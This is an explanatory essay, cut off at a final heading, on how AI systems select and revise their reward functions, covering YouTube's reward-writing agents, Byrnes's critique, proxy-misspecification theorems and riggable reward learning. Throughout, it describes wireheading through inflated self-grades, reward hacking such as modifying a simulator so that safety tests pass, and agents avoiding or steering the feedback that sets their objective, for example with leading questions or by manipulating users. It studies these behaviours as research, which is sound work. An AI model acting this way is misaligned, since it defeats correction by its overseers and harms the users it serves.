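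Feedback from a model worked here but worked badly in Gran Turismo, probably in part because the tasks differ. It is easy to see from a video whether a robot has picked up a cube, whereas judging sportsmanship requires noticing a brief bump between cars and deciding who was to blame.

Language models can also grade their own work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that human ability could limit a separate reward model, and that a reward model kept fixed during training cannot improve along with the language model. They had Meta's Llama 2 70B judge its own answers, then trained it on those judgements. After three rounds, it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated leaderboard. It also became better at judging answers.

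A model that assigns its own reward could give itself full marks. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines this in a setting where a model answers a question, grades its answer between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. A model that accurately grades its answer 0.7 gets less reward than one that writes nonsense and grades it 1. Training therefore favours a grade of 1 whatever the answer, and the experiments did find inflated grades. Yuan and colleagues' model had less incentive to inflate its grades, because they were used to choose between answers, and giving every answer full marks would not favour any of them. Even so, *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-driven training signals as often unstable and prone to drift.

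### YouTube's recommendation system

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how language-model agents at Google modify the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. The ranking model learns by reinforcement from real users' feedback, with a reward computed from what they do during a session. The agents, which run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, can rewrite that reward function as well as the ranking model's architecture and training algorithm.

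Wang and colleagues divide the problem into two levels, much as Silver and Sutton do, but at the upper level they evaluate reward functions and other settings by what the company calls its north star metrics. The company can measure these only by showing users the new rankings. The metrics play the same role as the user's rating in the fitness example.

An offline agent proposes the candidate reward functions. It queries user logs for patterns, such as whether people spend longer watching videos that get shared, and writes new functions based on what it finds. Wang and colleagues estimate that there are around a hundred signals and combinations to consider, including watch time, survey responses and measures of retention (whether people come back).

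The offline agent compares candidate rewards using a fixed measure, such as how closely the ranking model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. It can't compare them by how accurately a ranking model learns to predict each reward, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. Clicks alone are easier to predict than clicks combined with satisfaction, so the simpler reward would look better whether or not it served users.

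An online agent then ranks the candidates once a day, using the offline scores and any results from live tests. It trains the most promising ones, assigns them a share of YouTube's traffic and ends the tests of those that fall behind. Its instructions list the metrics in order of importance and set limits, such as keeping one metric from rising by more than 1%.

### The reward function the agent wrote

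The engineers' reward function had the form $(A+B)\,C$, where the letters stand for quantities that Wang and colleagues do not name. The agent multiplied it by a new factor:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \max\!\left(a,\; 1 - \frac{\max(0,x)}{b}\right)(A+B)\,C$$

The published code also leaves out the names and values behind $a$, $b$ and $x$. If $b$ is positive and $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the factor equals 1 when $x$ is zero or missing and shrinks steadily as $x$ grows until it reaches $a$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 10$, an $x$ of 5 would halve the reward and an $x$ of 8 or more would cut it to a fifth. Wang and colleagues say the new signal indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Presumably $x$ rises when the user is not, so a video playing to an idle viewer earns less reward. The agent kept the engineers' whole formula and added this discount.

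In a separate project, the agents tuned four numerical settings of the existing reward function. Engineers had tried for several months to find values that improved both the YouTube-wide metric and the watch-page metric, but failed. The agents found such values in two weeks, using only live tests. The table gives the change in each metric, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Change to the reward function | YouTube-wide metric | Watch-page metric |
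|---|---|---|
| New factor | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuning of four settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

These gains are tiny in percentage terms but respectable for a mature product. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the launches engineers had made by hand in the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% on the watch-page metric. The averages also include changes to architecture and training, so they don't measure how well the agents write rewards.

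Chance could explain part of the gains, because the agents run about a hundred experiments a week. If a hundred useless changes went through live tests, two or three would show a statistically significant gain by luck. The new factor's effect on the watch-page metric is more than seven times its standard error, which is too large to be luck. The two YouTube-wide gains are only about three times their standard errors, so they are less certain.

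### What the YouTube metrics measure

Because the live tests compare similar groups of users, they give good evidence that the new reward functions caused the metrics to rise. It is much harder to tell whether users were more satisfied. Wang and colleagues do not name the metrics, and they describe the aim sometimes as long-term satisfaction and sometimes as engagement or business results. They acknowledge that the company cannot observe satisfaction directly and has to infer it from delayed and noisy behaviour.

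Survey responses come closest to measuring approval, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether surveys are part of the north star metrics or the new reward function, or how much weight they carry. Watch time and retention measure engagement, which can rise while users' welfare falls.

The metrics can also give different results. One change to the architecture raised the watch-page metric by 0.12%, while the estimated YouTube-wide change was −0.02%, with an interval that included zero. If both metrics counted time spent, this could mean that the watch page had merely drawn people away from other parts of the site.

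The offline metric also affects the outcome, because it influences which candidates reach a live test. Suppose one reward function would lead people to watch fewer videos but enjoy them more. If the metric is how well the ranking model predicts long watches, that candidate may score badly and never reach a live test.

### Human checks

In the YouTube workflow, engineers give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the metrics at the end. In between, the agents write code, train models and decide which candidates to test on users. People chose the metrics and their order of importance, and the agents can't change those. Engineers working by hand run between one and about ten experiments a week, and each experiment takes them up to about ten hours. The agents' language-model bill was roughly $20,000 over six months.

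Other companies have kept more of these decisions with people. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system that ran 1,097 experiments on a recommendation model and accepted 325 of the changes. The best model raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test. Engineers kept control of the objective and reviewed the final model. In *AutoLR* (2026), agents do the research, coding and offline tests, but engineers decide which candidates to test live and which to adopt. YouTube's agents propose the objective and pick which versions users see in tests, so the final review has to catch any mistake that the metrics and limits miss.

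### Which systems come closest

| System | Who writes the candidates | What selects among them | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | Language model | Fitness function | Write the fitness function |
| RF-Agent (Gao and colleagues) | Language model | Task score, with the model's own estimate guiding the search | Define the task score |
| REvolve (Hazra and colleagues) | Language model | Human comparisons of videos | Judge every generation and comment |
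| Gran Turismo (Ma and colleagues) | Language model | Stored preferences, then a model's comparisons | Comment on the best agent in each round |
| RE-GoT (Yao and colleagues) | Language model | A model's feedback on videos steers revisions | Describe the task |
| Self-rewarding model (Yuan and colleagues) | The model writes answers, not reward functions | The model's own grades | Set up the training |
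| YouTube (Wang and colleagues) | Language-model agents | Offline yardstick, then live metrics | Supply the first idea, set the metrics and limits, review results |

REvolve comes closest to two-level selection by human feedback. People judge the behaviour that each reward function produces, and their judgements determine which reward functions are kept. But its evaluators watched a simulated car on a screen rather than riding in a car, and the reward function stops changing when the search ends. In the Gran Turismo system, human feedback guides what the language model writes next, but a model chooses between the agents.

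YouTube's system comes closest to the objective Silver and Sutton describe, which keeps changing while people use the product. Its users affect which reward function is chosen through what they watch and whether they return, probably without knowing that one is being tested. They can't tell the upper level what was wrong with a recommendation, as the fitness user can by writing that she is worn out. The system also pools their behaviour and selects one reward function for everyone on that part of the site.

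## What if every available objective leaves something out?

Feedback can move the system away from a bad objective, but only to another one that the system can represent. YouTube's agents had about a hundred signals and combinations to choose from, and the fitness assistant has three. A reward function is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from the people it should serve. When every candidate is misspecified, accurate feedback leads the system to the least bad one, and people might still be better off without the system.

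### A cheat that no weighting rules out

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, lists ways an agent could score well on Silver and Sutton's examples without helping anyone. For instance, it could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Byrnes, who works on how to give reinforcement learners safe motivations, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but disputes that they know, even in outline, how to make it safe.

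Suppose the fitness assistant persuades its user to strap her watch to a machine for an hour a day, and her sleep and heart rate that week are the same as in a week of real exercise.

| Week | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real exercise | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Watch on a machine | 10 | 8 | 6 |

For any weights, the difference in reward is

$$r_w(\text{machine}) - r_w(\text{exercise}) = 4w_1.$$

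With a positive weight on steps, the week with the machine ranks higher, and with a weight of zero the two weeks tie, so no set of non-negative weights ranks real exercise strictly higher. A negative weight would, but it would also rank a week on the sofa above both.

Suppose the user rates the exercise week 8 out of 10 and the machine week 2. Even if her feedback is honest and prompt, and the upper level reads it correctly, the best the upper level can do is set the weight on steps to zero. The assistant then gains nothing from using the machine or from getting her to walk.

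A neural network can do better than a weighted sum. It could subtract a penalty whenever steps and heart rate don't match, which would push the machine week below the exercise week. But if the machine ran more slowly and produced a 6 for steps, the two weeks would have identical readings, and no function of those readings could separate them. The system would need another source of information, such as a camera or the user's account of her week.

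### Byrnes's argument about the candidate set

Byrnes's main objection to the two-level scheme is that choosing well among objectives doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. His example has two buttons on a wall, marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses the button presses to set coefficients on a hundred measured inputs, such as the user's body mass index, the company's profits and the number of Facebook likes. Byrnes calls the space of possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" because, he argues, a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every one of them.

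The buttons and the hundred inputs are Byrnes's own reconstruction, which he qualifies with "a big 'if'". Silver and Sutton describe the mechanism in a few sentences and don't mention buttons or a number of signals. Their reward network also takes the user's conversations with the agent as input, so it could represent much more than a hundred coefficients can.

The logic doesn't depend on the number, though. Let $W(w)$ be the average welfare that results when the agent maximises $r_w$, and let $W_0$ be welfare with the agent switched off. Whatever procedure picks the weights, the result can't exceed

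$$\max_{w} W(w).$$

If that maximum is below $W_0$, even the best selection is worse than not running the agent. Adding "off" to the candidates limits the loss if the off switch works, but it doesn't produce a useful assistant.

The weak point is the premise that every candidate falls below $W_0$, because whether a reward function is dangerous depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that maximises steps but can only send messages might nag its user until she has a sore tendon. Byrnes imagines a more capable one that could threaten to kill her unless she did endless cardio, or drug her to increase her hours of sleep. If she asked for help with Spanish, it might bribe the examiner or gather money around the world in case it helped with her lessons. These examples assume enormous capability, and Byrnes accepts that developers today can usually fix a bad reward function by switching the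 agent off, editing the function and trying again. He expects this to stop working once agents can plan around the fix.

Byrnes supports the premise with an open challenge. He invites Silver and Sutton to write the code for a reward function that makes an agent care about human wellbeing, and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. Repeated successful attacks would be evidence for the premise, but they would not rule out a proposal that nobody has made yet. Byrnes claims only that nobody yet knows how to write a good reward function. He thinks one probably exists, because some very capable people have good values and something in the human brain must produce them.

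### When an incomplete proxy ends in loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, replaced the list of examples with a theorem. In their model, the state of the world consists of $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and her utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step to bring the proxy towards its maximum.

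For example, the fitness user splits ten free hours a week between exercise ($x$ hours) and friends ($y$ hours). Her utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra hour spent on either is worth less than the one before. The assistant's proxy is $x$ alone.

| Hours of exercise | Hours with friends | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
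| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

The first three hours that the assistant moves make her better off. The next three cancel that gain, and any more leave her worse off than when she started. As $x$ approaches 10, her utility falls without limit while the proxy keeps improving. A proxy that counted only time with friends would fail in the same way by moving hours in the opposite direction, so an upper level that had to pick one of these two proxies and keep it would have no good choice.

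Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved when this must happen. Their condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of physically possible states that give the person at least $u$ is compact, which here means closed and bounded. They explain this loosely as meaning that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Suppose the condition holds, and a robot's proxy is continuous, omits at least one attribute, and rises strictly with the attributes it includes. Then, for any chosen utility level, however low, a robot that drives the proxy to its limit will drive utility to that level or below if any one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Conversely, if any of those sets is not compact, this result fails for some incomplete proxy.

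The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If an hour of exercise were always as good as an hour with friends, the assistant could move hours between them forever without harm, and the sets would not be bounded. The logarithmic example illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly meet its assumptions, because the paper's utility function is defined for all real values and a logarithm only for positive ones.

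The result applies to more than weighted sums. It covers a neural network whose output rises with steps and sleep but omits friendship, just as it covers $x$, and a better learning algorithm doesn't help. But the result holds only under certain conditions. A reward that peaks at 8,000 steps a day does not rise strictly with steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If the user's contract guaranteed her two free evenings a week that no assistant could take away, the omitted attribute would have a floor and the loss would be limited. The theorem also requires the robot to optimize the proxy fully, which a weak assistant cannot do.

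Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a recommendation system in which the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. With revenue and engagement as the proxy, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then dropped. The other pairs also ended in a net loss. Attributes such as community wellbeing are hard to measure, so a real company's proxy is likely to omit them.

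### Changing the proxy in time

The same paper contains the best argument for adaptive selection. The theorem applies to a fixed proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to the set-up can turn the loss into a gain.

One approach is to limit the robot's impact. If it must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any improvement in a suitably chosen proxy is an improvement in utility. This is safe but can be restrictive. If all ten of the user's hours are in use, an assistant that may not change her time with friends can't add any exercise. It could help only if some of her hours were unused. The designer must also get the robot to leave alone many things that nobody has written down, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem.

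The other change is to let the person review the proxy at regular intervals and keep it, replace it or switch the robot off. Review alone guarantees nothing, because a careless robot could wreck an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first review. A person guarding against the worst case would therefore switch the robot off immediately. To avoid this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only when that frees resources it can use to increase the proxy.

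With an efficient robot, the user can make steady progress by always choosing the attributes that matter most at the moment. The paper measures how much an attribute matters by its sensitivity, the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources that increase uses. In the ten-hour example, the sensitivities are $1/x$ for exercise and $1/y$ for friends. They start at 0.5 and 0.125, so exercise is the right proxy. They are equal at five hours each, where the user should stop. Suppose the assistant moves one hour a week and she reviews it every two weeks. She overshoots to six hours of exercise, where her utility is 3.18, notices that friends now matter more, and changes the proxy. If the assistant moved all eight hours before her first review, she would have no time with friends left.

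Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure keeps raising utility as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the reviews and the leading attributes are not all equally sensitive. They also prove that, combined with limited impact, the procedure approaches the best possible state. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that people should revise objectives while the system runs, for which Silver and Sutton offered no such result.

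However, in the proof, the person has powers that a real user lacks. At each review she sees how every attribute has changed, including the ones that are hard to measure, and she knows how much each matters to her. The robot never interferes with her ability to change the proxy, although an agent may have reason to. She can also put any attribute into the proxy, though only a limited number at once.

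That last power bears directly on Byrnes's objection. If friendship can be added to the proxy next week, leaving it out this week does little harm. If the system has no way to represent friendship, the user can only switch the assistant off when she has had enough exercise. That happens to work in the example above because she started with too little exercise. If she had started with eight hours of exercise and two with friends, the set would lack the one objective that could help her.

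### Rewarding a step on the way

A reward function can also go wrong by including too much. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, start with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, vegetables are an instrumental goal, wanted for the sake of something else, and health is a terminal goal, wanted for itself. An assistant that mistakes vegetables for her terminal goal will cook more of them when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

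In the central example, an agent moves between three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives $-1$ and the terminal goal gives a large reward $M$. The agent can try to leave the common state at every step, but succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From the instrumental goal, it can either stay and receive $-1$ at every step or move to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

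With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, an agent that always moves on takes 52 steps on average to complete a round, 50 of them in the common state. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ per round, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except at the instrumental goal, where it gives +1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, each round is worth 21, or about 0.40 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal forever is worth 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst any policy can achieve.

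The proxy wrongly assigned the instrumental goal a twentieth of the terminal goal's value. The damage depends on how rarely the agent can reach the terminal goal. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, a round would take 12 steps and earn 1.75 per step under the same proxy, so the agent would keep moving as it should. It would stop doing so if $\varepsilon$ fell below $1/19$.

Marklund and colleagues describe a general version of the mistake. Let $r$ be the reward function that expresses a person's terminal goals, and let $V_*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning how much more reward than average she can expect from there onwards if the agent acts as well as possible. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

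$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. They prove that in the three-state example any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst outcome once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

This matters for systems that learn from human choices, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that a rater adds up only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that the rater also counts the value of the clip's final state. In that case, if the rater compares single moves from the same starting point and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward function equals $V_*$ plus a constant. Even unlimited feedback of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

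Something similar has happened in video games, as Marklund and colleagues note in an extended version of their paper. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned function rewarded being at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned from their transcripts might value the one-minute successes in themselves. Since a cured patient leaves, the system would then best meet its objective by keeping the patient at one minute.

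The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems. Rewarding a means isn't always a mistake, since the thirst penalty helped Singh and colleagues' simulated agent. They scored each reward function by its results, so their search would have discarded a function that kept the agent at the water.

Two-level selection partly shares this advantage. An upper level that waits for results can detect that the therapist's patients never recover, whereas a reward model fitted to approved transcripts cannot. But the patient's ratings are also human judgements, and he may rate each week highly because he thinks he is getting closer to a cure.

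### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a reward function needs before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider only consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. A rule against messaging the user after 10 p.m. scores an action, so their results don't cover it.

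Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ignorant agents. The first acts without knowing anything about its surroundings or what people want. A robot like this would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second understands the world very well but maximises an arbitrary reward function, and would rearrange the world into something people could hardly recognise. They assume that the second agent does much worse on average than the first, set a safety threshold between the two, and call performance below it catastrophic.

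Their main theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain for an agent that maximises it to stay above the threshold on average:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d(V^\dagger \,\|\, q).$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy $\hat r$ carries about the true preferences $r^*$. On the right, $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $q$ is the average result of capably maximising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half a standard deviation. The function $d(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart its two arguments are. A capable agent that tried to bring about a given outcome would have some average chance of success across the environments it might be in, and $p$ is the highest such average for any outcome.

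With a threshold of 0.5, a $q$ of 0.01 and a $p$ of one in a million, $d$ is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two clips supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices. REvolve collected 1,400 per task. Most of the bound's size comes from the factor $1/p$, which appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to give enough information about preferences to cover a million cases, of which perhaps one will arise.

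Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. They describe an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. To reduce outages, it might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for such an agent could take terabytes, and that a safe reward function might need millions or billions of them. These are informal guesses about the size of the terms in the bound, which nobody has measured.

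The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It treats the desirability of each outcome as independent of every other, so an assistant that learned that its user hates spraining her left ankle would learn nothing about her right one. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The assistant could then generalise from one ankle to the other, but not to her knees if they were in a different group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can stay just as high, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Both theorems also assume that what people want is unrelated to what an agent can achieve, which is doubtful because people form their wishes in the world the agent acts in.

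More important for selection by feedback, the designer supplies the proxy in advance, with no information about the environment beyond what the preferences reveal. But a user who rates the results of last week's plan needs to judge only outcomes that the assistant can bring about, so she may need to provide far fewer bits of information. Marklund and colleagues name continued learning of human preferences as one candidate remedy, but the agent would still have to learn the crucial bits before it did something irreversible.

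They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent is weak enough. For any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information, optimised to some limited degree, does better than the ignorant, harmless agent, provided that some of the options that agent rates as equally good would turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. It fits the ten-hour example, where the assistant's first three hours of changes helped, but a designer can't use the theorem to work out where to stop.

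### Richer candidates and objectives in words

Silver and Sutton could answer Byrnes by giving the system more objectives to choose from. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver imagines a system with the overall goal of supporting human wellbeing, though he doesn't claim to have the answers and says an enormous amount of research remains. If the system could use wellbeing itself as its top-level goal, nothing would be left out. But it would have to infer wellbeing from distress signals, ratings and other measurements, and Byrnes replies that an agent could exploit each of those too, including by pressuring people to give more favorable feedback.

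Another option is to state the objective in words. A language model could read a record of the user's week and judge whether the assistant had improved her fitness in the way she meant, instead of weighting steps and sleep. If she had mentioned the machine, the model could give that week a lower score, which no weighting of her watch's readings could do. She could also bring up her knee, her friends or anything else the designers had forgotten.

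Byrnes objects that a reward function consists of source code, so nobody can simply write "be helpful" into it. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because code can call a language model, as several systems that design their own rewards already do. In a note, he accepts that the code could contain its own learning system, but he expects the agent to still exploit the reward function in a different way, by looking for a week that the judge would wrongly approve. The Gran Turismo experiments give him some support, because a plain-English request for sportsmanship rarely produced it without human comments.

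Marklund and colleagues' results also cover rewards based on a constitution, a written list of principles for an AI system. But their bound counts information from every source, and language models learn from a vast amount of human writing about what people like and fear. The 2.3 million bits in the calculation above would take up less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel. If the amount of information actually needed is close to that, a language model might have enough. If it is millions of terabytes, no existing body of text would be enough. The dispute over objectives written in words therefore depends heavily on a quantity that people have only guessed at.

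Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. In a later talk, Sutton asked whether people were projecting their fear of strangers onto machines that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves predict future agents' abilities in their paper by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, and that one can predict the agents' motives the same way.

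A commenter on Byrnes's post defended Silver on more practical grounds, suggesting that the sketch is incomplete but that researchers will be able to improve it before any AI system can do irreparable damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof has a similar condition, which is that the robot must change the world slowly compared with the pace of the reviews. Byrnes doubts that anyone can count on such improvements arriving in time, since nobody will know whether the problem has a workable solution until someone finds one.

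Byrnes is much less worried about today's language models. A model that learns by predicting human text picks up human ways of behaving directly, so he thinks its apparent kindness is some evidence of real good behaviour. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would learn about people without learning to act like them. Byrnes compares this to watching someone queue for ice cream. The observer learns what queuing leads to, but won't want to queue unless he already wants ice cream. Writing in April 2025, Byrnes also saw a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour in language models as reinforcement learning became a larger part of their training. An agent that starts without human data, as Silver's company plans, would not inherit the human habits that Byrnes finds reassuring.

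## Can the agent steer the feedback that selects its objective?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular reviews can keep a robot useful, assuming that the robot never interferes with the reviews. But an agent that can predict a review's outcome may do better by interfering. Whether it has a reason to interfere depends on how its designers make it value a change of objective.

### Present values and future values

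Armstrong called this problem motivated value selection, and believed that his 2015 paper was the first to treat it formally. An agent that learns its values from people must already have some values while it learns, because otherwise it would have no reason to do anything. It can also predict what people will tell it, so it can avoid asking a question if it expects an unwelcome answer. Whether it does so depends on its current values. The conflict is worst for an agent that learns while it works, as the agents in Silver and Sutton's proposal would.

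In his main example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent can't tell whether morality requires cakes or deaths and gives each view a probability of 50%. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which view is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the cake is worth 0.5. Suppose it also uses these 50/50 values to judge what it would do after asking. Half the time it would bake the cake, worth 0.5, and half the time it would cause the deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so the agent doesn't ask.

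The designers can correct this by making the agent judge each later action by the values it will hold at the time. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. But the correction fails if the agent has already worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking would then lead to a single cake, worth 1, while staying undecided is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, the agent would have given something up to ask.

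The fitness assistant could have a similar incentive, depending on its training. If training rewards it for steps and it plans beyond the next rating, it has an incentive to keep its user from complaining, because an assistant with new weights would produce fewer steps. If training rewards it according to the weights in use at the time, it has an incentive to seek weights that are easy to satisfy. If feedback is its overall reward, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, it has an incentive to raise the user's ratings by any available means. Their sketch doesn't specify which kind of agent the system would be.

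### A leading question

Suppose the assistant has to find out which of two objectives its user wants. Objective A, more steps, is easy, and the assistant can earn 10 on it. Objective B, better sleep, is hard, and the assistant can earn only 2. A neutral question leaves the two equally likely, so asking it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A leading question, such as "Shall we build on your great week of walking?", secures objective A and is worth 10. If $p$ is the probability that the user's answer selects A, the value to the assistant is

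$$V(p) = 10p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 8p.$$

Ten extra percentage points of probability are worth 0.8, and the assistant would give up as much as 4 points to ask the leading question instead of the neutral one. The formula doesn't include what the user really wants.

The assistant could raise $p$ by altering the record of her answer. It could instead choose the wording, the timing or the evidence she sees before she answers. Or it could change her until she sincerely wants more steps.

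### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of learning that an agent can't steer. It describes a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that the process gives each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. An environment $\mu$ fully specifies how the world responds to the agent, including what people would answer if the agent asked them.

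A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, and the agent's beliefs about its reward come only from its beliefs about the environment:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but $\mu$ itself was fixed beforehand. Unriggable learning is a weaker requirement. Let $\bar R(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$ be the average of the reward functions after history $h$, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any earlier point $h_m$, the expected result

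$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, \bar R(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and riggable otherwise. In the example above, a neutral question leads to $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B$ and a leading question leads to $A$, so the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse doesn't hold. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, or plays black and gets a reward if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a 50% probability whether the agent swaps them or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because it can then earn either reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

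Armstrong's 2015 paper has a stricter condition, which requires that, given any fact, no action change the expected probability that a utility function is correct. He called a version of this "conservation of expected ethics". The condition would forbid the swap because, given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability of the white reward from 1 to 0. But Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

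A theorem in the 2020 paper is a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. An uninfluenceable process can therefore still lead to bad behaviour. The chess player that loses on purpose, for example, must have an uninfluenceable counterpart that does the same. The counterpart's reward functions can be odd mixtures, such as one and a half times one reward minus half of another. The objective in an uninfluenceable process depends on facts the agent can't set, but someone still has to choose sensible facts for it to depend on.

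### Pointless questions and unasked ones

To show what goes wrong, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid. An agent doesn't know whether it should become a banker or a doctor, and the first parent it asks determines which. Its father is one square to the west and its mother is two squares to the east. Money worth 10 to a banker is to the north, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor is to the south. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

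They compared a standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They counted the mother's answer as correct, so the counterfactual agent has the right objective by definition.

| What the agent knows about the answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
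|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, on either career | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The first process is uninfluenceable, the second is unriggable but influenceable, and the last two are riggable. In the third row, the agent walks to its mother for an answer it can already predict, because its objective becomes certain only when it hears the answer. In the last row, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. It avoids both because staying undecided lets it count half the value of the money.

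A riggable process can also lead the agent to choose actions that are worse under every objective it might adopt. Suppose the agent loses an extra point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. If she will say banker and the father will say doctor, the agent still asks her, because it scores 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking him. Likewise, the fitness assistant would ask its leading question even if it lost 3 points under both objectives by doing so, since it would still score 7 rather than 6. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never lead to such choices, and that every riggable process would do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

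They think a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Two-level selection is meant to let people modify the objective while the system runs, so it is almost certainly riggable too.

### Removing the incentive

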